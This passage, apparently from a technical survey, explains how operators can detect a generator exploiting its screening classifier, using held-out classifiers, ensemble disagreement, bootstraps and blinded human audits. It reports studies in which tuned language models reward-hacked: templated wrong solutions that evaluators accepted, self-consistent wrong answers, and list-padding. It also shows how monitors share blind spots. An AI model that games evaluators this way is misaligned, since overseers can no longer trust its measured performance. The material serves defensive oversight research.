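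Suppose the measured control score for the tuned generator is 0.65. This is 0.07 below the expected value, which means that high screening scores no longer carry over to the control classifier as well as they did. Comparing raw control scores would miss this problem, because 0.65 is slightly higher than the baseline's 0.63. The correction can also show that a gap that looks like a problem is not one.

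The operator also needs to know how far the observed value could fall below the expected one by chance. Langevin and colleagues divided the range of optimization scores into 25 equal bands. For each generated molecule, they drew ten control scores at random from the baseline molecules in its band. The range that contained 95% of these draws was the *tolerance interval*. They would conclude that the generator had exploited its classifier only if the observed control scores fell below this interval. On all three original datasets, the control scores stayed above the interval's lower limit.

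This result is weaker than it sounds because the tolerance interval describes how much individual molecules vary, whereas the observed scores were averages over many molecules, which vary much less. Suppose the expected control score is 0.70 and the scores of individual molecules have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the scores are roughly normal, the tolerance interval extends down to about 0.41, while the average of 200 molecules should fall below 0.68 only about 2.5% of the time. An average of 0.50 would be overwhelming evidence of a shortfall, but it would still be well inside the tolerance interval.

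An operator who wants to detect modest exploitation should therefore calculate an interval for the average. One way is to resample the baseline episodes with replacement, recalculate P(c | s), draw as many control scores as there are generated episodes, and average them. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. If groups of episodes share a starting state, the operator should resample whole groups, because episodes within a group tend to resemble each other.

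The other difficulty, as with calibration for selection, is that the baseline has few samples at the highest scores. If the baseline comes from a simulator, the operator can produce more episodes until some reach that range. When the baseline can't be extended, as with a fixed set of laboratory results, the comparison should stop at the highest score band that has enough baseline episodes, and the operator should report how much of the tuned output scores above that band.

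### Two tasks on which the classifiers agreed

Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks to test whether control scores would still lag if the classifiers agreed at the start. For the target ALDH1, they selected chemically similar molecules, paired them, and put one member of each pair in each half of the data. For JAK2, they kept the original data but made the random forests less sensitive to individual molecules by using 200 trees instead of 100 and requiring at least three training molecules at the end of every branch instead of one. They also started the generators from the held-out molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random subset of ChEMBL.

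With these changes, the control scores closely followed the optimization score on both tasks. This is good evidence that the earlier gap came largely from the classifiers and the starting molecules, and that better classifiers reduce it. But the pairing made the ALDH1 data control less independent. Nearly every molecule in one half had a very similar molecule in the other, so the two classifiers probably learned many of the same mistakes, and exploiting those mistakes would have raised both scores.

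On ALDH1, the text-writing network produced some molecules that no chemist would consider for a drug, with repeated tetrazole rings and long chains of bonded sulphur atoms. The classifiers were trained to predict activity, not stability or ease of manufacture, so these molecules do not prove that the activity predictions were wrong. They do show that agreement between classifiers is evidence only about the property they were trained to predict.

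Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not rule out exploitation, since it shows only that initial disagreement could explain the whole gap. In their discussion, however, they attribute the gap to initial disagreement rather than to exploitation, a conclusion the tolerance intervals cannot support.

The dispute also matters less to someone who wants active molecules than to someone who wants to know whether the generator exploited its classifier. If the baseline data predict a control score of 0.2 for the best molecules, most of them are probably inactive either way. An operator can check this before tuning by calculating P(c | s). If the classifiers already disagree about top-scoring episodes, collecting more labels makes more sense than tuning the generator.

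### Errors that more data cannot remove

Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, took up the dispute mathematically. They considered the common practice of tuning a generator against a predictor and then reporting the same predictor's average score as the generator's performance. Let f be the predictor learned from N labelled molecules, f∞ the predictor that the same method would learn from unlimited data, and f\* the true property. The average amount by which the reported score is too high is

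average of (f − f∞) + average of (f∞ − f\*),

where both averages are over the generated molecules and over possible training samples.

The first term is the *reuse-and-finiteness bias*, which arises because the sample is finite and serves both to tune the generator and to evaluate it. Kajino and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/N once the sample size N is moderately large. If the predictor is right on average and the generator is the best possible one for it, the bias never makes the result look worse than it is.

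The second term is the *misspecification bias*, which remains even with unlimited data. It arises when the predictor's design cannot represent the truth, and it tends to grow as the generated molecules become less like the labelled ones. A classifier that reads eight frames per clip has this bias for anything that happens between those frames.

A data control can miss a lot because it has the same design as the optimization classifier. With enough data, both would converge on f∞. A gap between them can reveal errors caused by the particular training sample, but not the difference between f∞ and the truth. To detect that difference, the operator needs a classifier with a different design or a different kind of evidence.

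Kajino and colleagues also found a weakness in splitting the data. The held-out half is used to train a new predictor, which has its own errors because it learned from limited data, whereas an ordinary test set is only used to take an average. They recommend a bootstrap instead, which resamples the full dataset many times, and they prove that it estimates the reuse-and-finiteness bias more accurately than a split. In their experiments, both biases were large enough to matter. They could correct the reuse-and-finiteness bias, but reducing the misspecification bias meant accepting a worse-performing generator, for instance by keeping it close to the labelled molecules.

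If an operator has only a few hundred labels, setting half aside for the held-out classifier also makes the screening classifier worse and therefore easier to exploit. The operator might do better to train the screening classifier on all the labels and use a publicly available model with a different design as the held-out classifier.

### Independent critics for image generators

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trains against a second network that learns to tell its images from real ones. In one version, the second network is called a *critic* and estimates the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of generated and real images, which is roughly how far one distribution must move to become the other. Since the generator trains to reduce this estimate, a low value from the same critic is weak evidence that the images are good.

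In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained a new critic only for evaluation, and the generator never trained on the critic's output. The critic learned to give high values to a validation set of real face photographs and low values to the generator's images. They kept the critic's architecture and weight limits the same across experiments so that they could compare distances between runs.

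The independent critic showed that the generated images were much closer to the training photographs than to a separate set of test photographs, which meant the generator had overfitted. It also showed that some generators got gradually worse on the validation measure as training continued. Danihelka and colleagues warn that looking at the samples can be misleading in such cases.

Unlike the classifier controls above, this method requires real examples instead of labels, and its critic trains on the current generator's output, so it can learn to recognize flaws that no earlier generator had. For robot episodes, an operator could train a fresh critic to distinguish accepted episodes from real footage, once for the baseline generator and once for the tuned one. However, the critic responds to every difference from real footage, including harmless ones such as a change in lighting. An increase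 in distance is therefore a reason to look at the episodes, but it doesn't measure what share of them are bad.

The same study hints that an independent critic can miss the same defects as the critic used in training. Danihelka and colleagues used a generator for which they could calculate the exact probability of any image. The GAN-trained version concentrated nearly all its probability in a region of almost zero volume, and it assigned real photographs a lower likelihood than a uniform distribution would. The training critic had not prevented this, and the researchers suggest that recognizing the excessively correlated pixels might take a more powerful one. Their independent critic had the same design limits, so it would probably have missed the defect too.

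Image researchers also evaluate generators with a fixed network. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality, passes real and generated images through Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. It compares the mean and covariance of 2,048 internal features for the two sets, and a lower distance is better. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) examines how much FID depends on ImageNet's categories. Selecting generated images to match the classifier's features can lower FID without changing any individual image. Most generators are trained without Inception-V3, but it is no longer a held-out classifier once someone selects images by its features. The operator then needs a network with different features to judge the result.

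### Shared blind spots

The invented example above assumed that the held-out classifier catches 90% of bad episodes wherever they come from. Now suppose it shares a blind spot with the screening classifier and misses all of the tuned generator's bad episodes that fall within it. It still catches 90% of other bad episodes and wrongly flags 5% of good ones.

| Bad episodes in a shared blind spot | True bad share | Flagged share | Change from the baseline's 10.6% |
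|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 36% | +26 points |
| Half | 36.7% | 20% | +9 points |
| All | 36.7% | 3% | −7 points |

If half of them are shared, the operator would still notice a rise but would seriously underestimate it. If more than about 78% are shared, the flagged fraction falls below the baseline's and the generator appears to have improved. As with the screening classifier, an accuracy test on ordinary episodes would not reveal the problem.

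Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide evidence that language models share many errors. They start from an existing measure called *error consistency*, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Error consistency is

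κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

κ is 0 if the errors overlap as much as they would by chance and 1 if the two models are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. For multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues refine κ by using the probability each model assigns to each option and counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. For plain accept-or-reject decisions, their measure reduces to κ.

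Suppose the screening and held-out classifiers are each right on 93% of 1,000 labelled episodes, so each makes 70 errors. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 5 episodes. If both are wrong on 35, they share half their errors. They are then both right or both wrong on 93% of episodes, compared with the 87% expected if errors were independent, which gives a κ of 0.46.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge whether 39 models had answered difficult exam questions correctly, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because stronger models are both more accurate and more similar to a strong judge, but the relationship held for every judge after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed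 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

When the generator is a language model, as in text-based world models, similarity between the held-out classifier and the generator is a separate concern from similarity between the two classifiers. If the generator wrongly shows a phone app saving a form automatically, a held-out classifier with similar training may make the same mistake and accept the episode. The held-out classifier should therefore differ from the generator as well as from the screening classifier.

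A model from another company may not be independent enough. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, grouped them by accuracy, and measured how similar each model's errors were to those of other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate groups had more similar errors, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture might not be enough to avoid it.

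These results are correlations, since nobody has a way to make a model's errors less similar without also changing its abilities. The models mostly date from 2024 and answered exam questions, so the figures can't be applied directly to current models or to video. But the results are a strong reason to measure how much two classifiers' errors overlap instead of assuming that classifiers with different names make different errors.

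When measuring exploitation, κ matters less than the share of the screening classifier's wrongly accepted episodes that the held-out classifier also accepts. In the worked example, the screening classifier accepted 40 bad baseline episodes. A held-out classifier that misses 10% of bad episodes would accept about 4 of them if its errors were independent of the screening classifier's. If it accepts 20, the two classifiers make many of the same errors even before tuning. This check needs labelled episodes, and a low overlap on baseline episodes doesn't guarantee a low overlap after tuning.

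### Wear from repeated use

A held-out classifier becomes less independent each time the operator uses it to make a decision about the generator. For example, an operator might save 20 copies of the generator during tuning, run the held-out classifier on each copy's accepted episodes, and keep the copy with the smallest share of flagged episodes. This is again best-of-n selection, applied to copies of the generator instead of episodes.

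Part of the resulting error comes from chance. If all 20 copies have a true flagged share of 20% and the operator checks 400 episodes from each, the standard error is 2 percentage points. The lowest of 20 such measurements will on average be 3.7 points below the true share, so the chosen copy will appear to have a flagged share of about 16%. The operator can remove this error by generating new episodes from the chosen copy and measuring again.

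New episodes do not help with the other part, which comes from shared blind spots. Suppose one copy has a bad share of 15%, with none of its bad episodes in a shared blind spot, and another has a bad share of 30%, with three-quarters of its bad episodes in a shared blind spot. With the error rates used above, the held-out classifier flags about 18% of the accepted episodes from the first copy and 10% from the second. The operator would keep the second copy, the worse generator, and would make the same choice after repeating the measurement with the same classifier.

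Renz and colleagues' advice to stop optimizing when the control score levels off has this weakness in a mild form. It is a sensible use of a control classifier because a single stopping decision applies little pressure, but the control score at the stopping point is no longer an independent estimate of quality. The pressure increases if the operator keeps adjusting the settings and rerunning the tuning until the control scores look good. If the operator adds the held-out classifier's score to the reward, the held-out classifier becomes part of the screening classifier.

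The simplest protection is to use one held-out classifier to help choose among copies of the generator, and a second, unused until the operator has chosen, to measure the chosen copy. If the result leads to more tuning, the second classifier has also influenced the generator. It can then be used for choosing, but the next measurement needs a new classifier. The operator should record how many decisions each classifier has influenced.

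Rotating among several classifiers spreads the selection pressure across them, so a generator scores well only if its samples pass all of them. This helps only if the classifiers have different blind spots. Three classifiers trained on the same data with different seeds will share most of the blind spots that come from that data, so the third will add little new information once the operator has made many choices using the first two.

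Retraining can restore more of the lost independence, depending on what changes. A new seed removes only quirks of the old training run. New labelled episodes from the baseline generator also remove chance patterns in the old training data. Closing a blind spot that the generator reached during tuning requires training examples from that blind spot, so people need to label some of the tuned generator's accepted episodes. The independent critic of Danihelka and colleagues does not need these labels because it learns from real footage and the generator's current output, but it still has the weaknesses of its architecture.

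An operator can check whether repeated use has made a held-out classifier less reliable by training a replacement and scoring the same episodes with both. Some disagreement is normal, so the operator again uses the matched-score baseline. The operator measures how the replacement's score depends on the old classifier's score for baseline episodes, then uses that relationship to predict the replacement's average score for the tuned generator. If the measured average is clearly lower than predicted, the old classifier has begun to give the tuned generator's output scores that are too high, and the operator should redo any recent choices that relied on it.

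## Disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers

An operator who can train one held-out classifier can usually train several. Together with the screening classifier, they form an *ensemble*, and *ensemble disagreement* is how much the members' scores differ on the same episode. The operator can measure it without deciding which member is right. If the members give similar scores to the baseline generator's accepted episodes but very different scores to the tuned generator's, tuning has probably moved the output beyond what the classifiers' training data covered.

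### Why classifiers that agreed begin to differ

Training data determine a classifier's behaviour only on episodes that resemble them. Two classifiers trained on the same labelled episodes with different random seeds will both accept a cup that rests on a table and reject one that sinks through it. But if the data include no half-transparent cups, each classifier's score for one depends on chance factors such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem *underspecification*.

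Tuning the generator against the first classifier leads it toward episodes that score highly because of the model-specific blind spots described earlier. The second classifier has different blind spots, so it will usually give those episodes lower scores.

### Measuring disagreement

Here are made-up scores from five classifiers for three accepted episodes. The screening classifier's score comes first, and the threshold is 0.5.

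| Episode | Scores | Standard deviation | Members that would reject it | Mean minus minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90, 0.88, 0.92, 0.91, 0.89 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Bad, in the screening classifier's blind spot | 0.95, 0.30, 0.70, 0.40, 0.65 | 0.23 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Bad, in a blind spot shared by all five | 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) tracks the standard deviation of the members' scores during tuning because the optimizer tends to find answers that fool some members but not others. The operator can also calculate the share of accepted episodes that at least one member would reject, or the average gap between the mean and minimum scores, which is sensitive to a single low score. All of these measures detect the second episode in the table, but none can distinguish the third from the first.

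The operator should compare each signal with its value on the baseline generator's accepted episodes, using the same members, threshold and starting states. If four other members each independently reject 5% of good episodes, 19% of good episodes are rejected by at least one of them. With nine other members, that share rises to 37%, even though neither the generator nor the classifiers have got worse.

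Scores also need a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons can add any constant to the scores of all answers to the same prompt without changing its preferences, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that keeps scores near zero. Classifiers trained on separate accept-or-reject labels don't have this problem. But their scores can't exceed 1, so the variance may shrink only because tuning has pushed every score toward 1. Comparing episodes with similar screening scores, as in the matched-score baseline, avoids this.

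To flag individual episodes, the operator can set a cutoff from the baseline. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats an answer as unusual if its disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the baseline generator's average. If disagreement is roughly normally distributed, about 2.5% of baseline samples exceed this cutoff, so it is worth investigating if a much larger share of the tuned generator's samples do.

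### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much it matters where the differences between ensemble members come from. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles faithfully.

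On ordinary validation data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points depending on the task and size. They differed much more when one of them was used to choose the best of n answers. The other models gave the chosen answers lower scores than that model did, and models with a different pretraining seed gave much lower scores than those that shared its pretraining. Larger reward models had the same problem. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

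As reinforcement learning on the Reddit task continued, the models agreed less about how to rank the generator's answers, especially if they had different pretraining and the KL penalty was weak. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed will therefore understate exploitation, because the members share any errors that came from pretraining.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers used ensembles to choose answers. On the Reddit task, they averaged the scores of five of the largest reward models and used an even larger reward model as the judge. The chosen summaries beat the baseline generator's on 90% of prompts when the five models had different pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when a single reward model made the choice. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so its errors may have resembled theirs.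 A separate language model, used as a second judge, detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

Some exploits worked on every member of the ensemble. On the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up about half of the answers from generators tuned on three of the five members and from the generator tuned on the whole ensemble. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. Generators tuned for faithfulness learned to write short summaries with few numbers, since a vague summary contains little that could be false.

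Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. All members might then classify the motionless robot episodes described earlier as good.

### Cautious scores and noisy labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, is more optimistic. It uses a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people and reverses a random 25% of its preferences to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Each ensemble has five reward models trained on the same data with different fine-tuning seeds. The researchers compared three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

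The first experiments chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when answers were chosen by the ensemble's mean score, but not when they were chosen by the minimum or with a variance penalty. This is indirect evidence that disagreement is informative, because both successful scores penalize it and the mean does not. Compared with the average for single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

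Under reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty on KL divergence eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline required a penalty 20 times larger, which considerably reduced the final gold score.

The synthetic labels probably explain much of the difference between the two papers. The gold model is right by definition, and randomly reversing labels doesn't create the consistent biases that every ensemble member can learn from human labels. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human labels, say their results are less encouraging about ensembles.

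*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a generator tuned on a proxy does nearly as well by the gold standard if the two give similar scores on the untuned model's output. It uses this result to explain why averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share.

The advantage of cautious scores over a plain mean has been harder to reproduce. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) chose among up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean of five reward models gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by single models (interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other way of combining the five, including the minimum and a variance penalty, was clearly better than the mean. The test was not very sensitive, because the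 generator answered only 3% of the problems correctly. Eisenstein and colleagues, who chose among at most 64 answers, also found small differences between methods of combining scores. Cautious scores may matter mainly at the much higher pressure that Coste and colleagues applied.

### Training classifiers to disagree

An ordinary ensemble only reveals disagreements that arise by accident. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, instead train new classifiers to contradict the existing one wherever the training data allow it. Their test asks whether a small batch of unlabelled samples lies outside the range in which a classifier is reliable. Applied to screening, it would work as follows:

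1. Take the screening classifier, its labelled training data, and a batch of, say, 20 accepted episodes from the tuned generator.
2. Train a new classifier of the same design to get the training data right and to reject the 20 episodes. Give each episode in the batch a weight of 1/21. Rejecting all 20 is then worth less than getting one more training example right, so the new classifier disagrees only where this doesn't conflict with what it learned.
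3. Remove the episodes it managed to reject, and train another classifier on the rest. Repeat until five classifiers have been trained or no episodes remain. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch that at least one of them rejected.
4. Run the same procedure 100 times on batches of 20 accepted episodes from the baseline generator, which the screening classifier did not train on. If the tuned batch's disagreement rate is above the 95th percentile of these results, report a shift.

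A flexible classifier can learn to reject some ordinary episodes. The last step corrects for this and fixes the false alarm rate at about 5%. A classifier trained for long enough can also learn to contradict the original on everything, so training must stop early if accuracy on separate, known data drops.

Ginsberg and colleagues measured how often the test detected three real shifts. The first was from a standard set of small photographs to a newer set collected to resemble it. The other two were to tissue images and heart patients' records from other hospitals. Here are the detection rates for batches of 10, 20 and 50 samples:

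| Shift | Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | Trained to disagree, disagreement | Trained to disagree, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 23%, 40%, 74% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 35%, 56%, 92% |
| Tissue images | 10%, 11%, 13% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 97%, 100%, 100% |
| Heart records | 2%, 0%, 32% | 24%, 57%, 82% | 45%, 88%, 100% |

The entropy version averages the probabilities from all the classifiers, including the original, and measures how evenly that average is spread across the classes for each sample. It is usually at least as sensitive, and much more so on the heart records. Each detection rate comes from 100 random batches, so differences of a few points could be chance. The gain over an ordinary ensemble on the tissue images is much larger than that. With 50 samples, the ordinary ensemble detected the shift only slightly more often than the false alarm rate.

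This method could also expose a blind spot that an ordinary ensemble's members share. Five ordinary classifiers may all accept motionless episodes because they extrapolate in the same way. If the training data don't require accepting these episodes, a classifier trained to reject them can do so without losing accuracy on the known data. But if the data include such episodes with the wrong label, the new classifier will learn to accept them too.

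A detected shift does not mean that the tuned episodes are bad. In one of the paper's examples, a model had trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, and the test quickly detected a shift in photographs of others. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* that the earlier test has no guarantee against false alarms when a shift leaves accuracy unchanged. It also needs the original training data each time it runs.

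Nguyen and colleagues replace the repeated training with random samples of the classifier's final layer, and compare the highest disagreement rate among those samples with its usual range. They prove, under assumptions about the shift, that this version detects harmful changes and resists false alarms on harmless ones. Varying only the final layer limits the diversity of the predictions, so they had to add randomness to the predicted labels. The method may also miss a blind spot from earlier layers. Both papers tested naturally occurring shifts, and a generator tuned against the classifier could produce shifts that are harder to detect.

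### Checking the signal against labels

Before relying on disagreement, the operator should check that it separates bad episodes from good ones. This requires gold-standard labels for a random sample of perhaps 200 of the tuned generator's accepted episodes. The usual summary is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen bad episode has higher disagreement than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

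In the earlier blind-spot example, 36.7% of accepted episodes were bad, so 200 labeled episodes would include about 73 bad ones. A signal with no predictive value would then have an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. At the baseline generator's rate of 6.6%, the sample would include only about 13 bad episodes, and the range would widen to about 0.34–0.66.

The operator shouldn't pool episodes from the two generators to get more bad ones, because pooling can inflate the AUROC. Suppose every tuned episode has higher disagreement than every baseline episode, but within each group disagreement is unrelated to quality. If the operator pools 1,000 accepted episodes from each generator, the AUROC is 0.72, because most of the bad episodes are tuned and most of the good ones are not. Disagreement would still be useless for finding bad episodes in the tuned set. *RH-Detect* (2026),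 a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, also reports the average AUROC within each source because pooling sources can inflate it in this way. For robot episodes, the operator should also check the ranking within each type of task, since difficult scenes can increase both disagreement and the number of bad episodes.

Published checks suggest that disagreement is often a weak predictor of error on ordinary samples. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, labelled summaries with a reward model trained on all the available human data, then trained ensembles on some of those labels. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. In a separate experiment with human labels, choosing the 4,096 training examples by disagreement was no better than random choice. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar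 because they all started from the same pretrained model. Later results from ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds support this explanation.

Disagreement can be a much better signal on samples far from the baseline. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models with different seeds on labels from a gold model. On the baseline generator's answers, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05. They then trained a generator to produce answers that the first reward model scored highly and the second scored poorly. On those answers, the correlation was −0.70. This is a favourable case, because the generator was trained to produce disagreement, and one tuned in the usual way may produce less of it. But it shows that a poor result on baseline samples doesn't rule out a useful signal after tuning, so the operator should check the signal on the tuned generator's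 output.

### False alarms and shared blind spots

Disagreement can rise because the generator starts producing good episodes of a new kind. For example, if tuning introduces glass cups, which were absent from the classifiers' training data, the classifiers may give the same episode very different scores even when its physics is correct. The operator can check this by using the same ensemble to score real or simulated footage of glass cups. If disagreement is equally high on this footage, which is known to be good, novelty is enough to explain the rise.

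Ambiguity is another cause of false alarms. Gleave and Irving distinguish uncertainty that more training data could reduce from uncertainty in the labels themselves. Suppose people are evenly divided over whether a robot placed a cup close enough to its target, and five well-trained classifiers score the episode at 0.48, 0.49, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. With a threshold of 0.5, two would reject it, although the scores hardly differ. The share of episodes with at least one rejection is therefore more sensitive to borderline cases than the variance. If that share rises but the variance doesn't, the operator should check whether the generator is producing more borderline episodes.

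Shared blind spots cause the opposite error, in which disagreement stays low on bad episodes. Afrin and Shihab describe this mathematically. Suppose each member's error is c + u, where c is common to all members and u is specific to one, with all the components independent. With J members,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores. The common error does not appear in the second formula. Take two ensembles of five members. In one, Var(c) is 0.9 and Var(u) is 0.1. Its disagreement is only 0.08, but the variance of its average error is 0.92. In the other, the two variances are reversed, so disagreement is 0.72 and the variance of the average error is 0.28. The ensemble that disagrees more is the more accurate one. Comparing the disagreement of different ensembles therefore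 says little about which is safer to use.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the members' scores can reveal the error they share. If every member gives smooth motion an undeserved bonus of 0.2, the scores are the same as they would be if smooth motion really made episodes better by 0.2. Only outside information, such as labels, can distinguish the two cases.

In tests on real models, averaging four reward models reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would have. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the tests measured error against another learned model, whose mistakes look like errors common to all four. Still, the result fits the evidence that language models share many errors.

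The operator therefore has to label some episodes that all members accept. Suppose the tuned generator has 10,000 accepted episodes. Of these, 2,000 have high disagreement, and 60% of them are bad. The other 8,000 have low disagreement, and 10% of them are bad. An operator who labelled only the high-disagreement episodes would miss 800 of the 2,000 bad episodes, or 40%.

### Using the ensemble as the filter

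The experiments above suggest that screening with the whole ensemble often improves the accepted samples, but it also changes what disagreement among the members can measure. If the filter accepts only episodes that every member would accept, the share of accepted episodes that at least one member rejects is zero by construction. If the filter instead penalises variance in the members' scores, it favours episodes on which they agree, whether they are right or wrong. Tuning the generator on either score also trains it to produce such episodes.

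Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show that an average of several models can fail in the same way. They trained a language model on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The reward was the average log-probability that four evaluators, each from a different model family, assigned to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Three evaluators were fixed, and the fourth was the model in training. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising. The model had found templates for wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted.

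*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) rewarded a model for agreement among its own answers to the same question. After 846 training steps, the model answered "0" to two unrelated science questions, even though it had reached the correct results in its written reasoning. All its attempts agreed, so it received the maximum reward.

An ensemble used for filtering therefore needs a separate ensemble to measure exploitation, preferably with different pretraining, and some gold-standard labels to detect errors the two ensembles share. A few trusted answers can also make the filter harder to exploit. When Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single evaluator and gave it the correct answers for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With correct answers for only 1%, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse.

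## Human audits of accepted samples

Most of the earlier methods need gold-standard labels at some point, and for many kinds of episode only people can supply them. An operator who is already paying for labels can measure exploitation directly by having people label accepted episodes from both the tuned and the baseline generator.

### Running the audit

1. Write a definition of a bad episode before anyone looks at the tuned generator's output. Decide, for instance, whether a cup that passes through a table edge for a single frame counts as bad.
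2. Generate episodes with both generators from the same starting states, screen them at the same threshold, and draw accepted episodes at random, for example 200 from each generator.
3. Add a few rejected episodes, shuffle everything together, and remove anything that reveals the generator or the classifier's score.
4. Have the raters practise on a shared set and discuss their disagreements. Then have them label the real episodes independently, without showing any rater the same starting state twice.
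5. Give a random fifth of the episodes from each generator to a second rater.
6. Reveal the sources only when the labels are final, and calculate each generator's bad share.

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the research organisation METR, used much of this design. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, in which automated tests decide whether a fix is correct. Four maintainers of three such projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests, and said whether they would accept each one. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each fix.

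The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. Without that comparison, METR would have blamed the AI models for rejections that came from the maintainers' strictness. After adjusting for that strictness, METR estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. They rejected some for bugs and others for poor style, so counting only bugs would have given a lower bad share. The study measures a bad share and not exploitation, because the human fixes show how strict the maintainers were but don't come from a baseline generator.

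Raters should not see the classifier's verdict either. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether language models recommend titles that exist in a catalogue. Its labelling form displayed an automatic judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls labels toward the judge. METR's maintainers could not run the tests themselves, so METR told them that the fixes had passed, and this may have made them less alert to bugs. Including some rejected episodes helps, since raters then can't assume that everything has passed.

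Blinding can still fail if raters can recognise tuned episodes, for example by their unusually smooth motion. To check for this, the operator can ask raters to guess each episode's source after labelling it. If raters guess correctly clearly more often than chance, their expectations may have influenced their labels.

The second labels give a rough estimate of how often raters make mistakes. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites, and a second expert repeated part of the work. The two agreed on 89.3% of the attempts both judged. If both make independent mistakes at the same rate e, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the attempts, which makes e about 5.7%. Agreement cannot reveal mistakes that both raters make. The operator should calculate agreement separately for each generator, because lower agreement on tuned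 episodes suggests they are harder to judge.

### What a few rejected samples add

A small sample of rejected episodes is enough for a useful estimate of the false acceptance rate. In the worked example, with labels on accepted episodes alone, the baseline's rate could be anywhere from 9% to 100%. If people also label 30 rejected episodes and find 28 bad, the range narrows to about 9% to 12%, allowing for sampling error in those 30 labels.

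Auditing rejected episodes can also show whether the classifier is discarding good ones. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one problem. METR could therefore treat test failures as real failures without much error.

### Stratified sampling and weights

Most episodes in a random sample are ordinary. The operator can instead divide the accepted episodes into groups, called strata, and label more from the groups likely to contain bad ones. The estimate stays unbiased if the operator weights each labelled episode by the number of episodes it represents, which is the size of its stratum divided by the number labelled in it.

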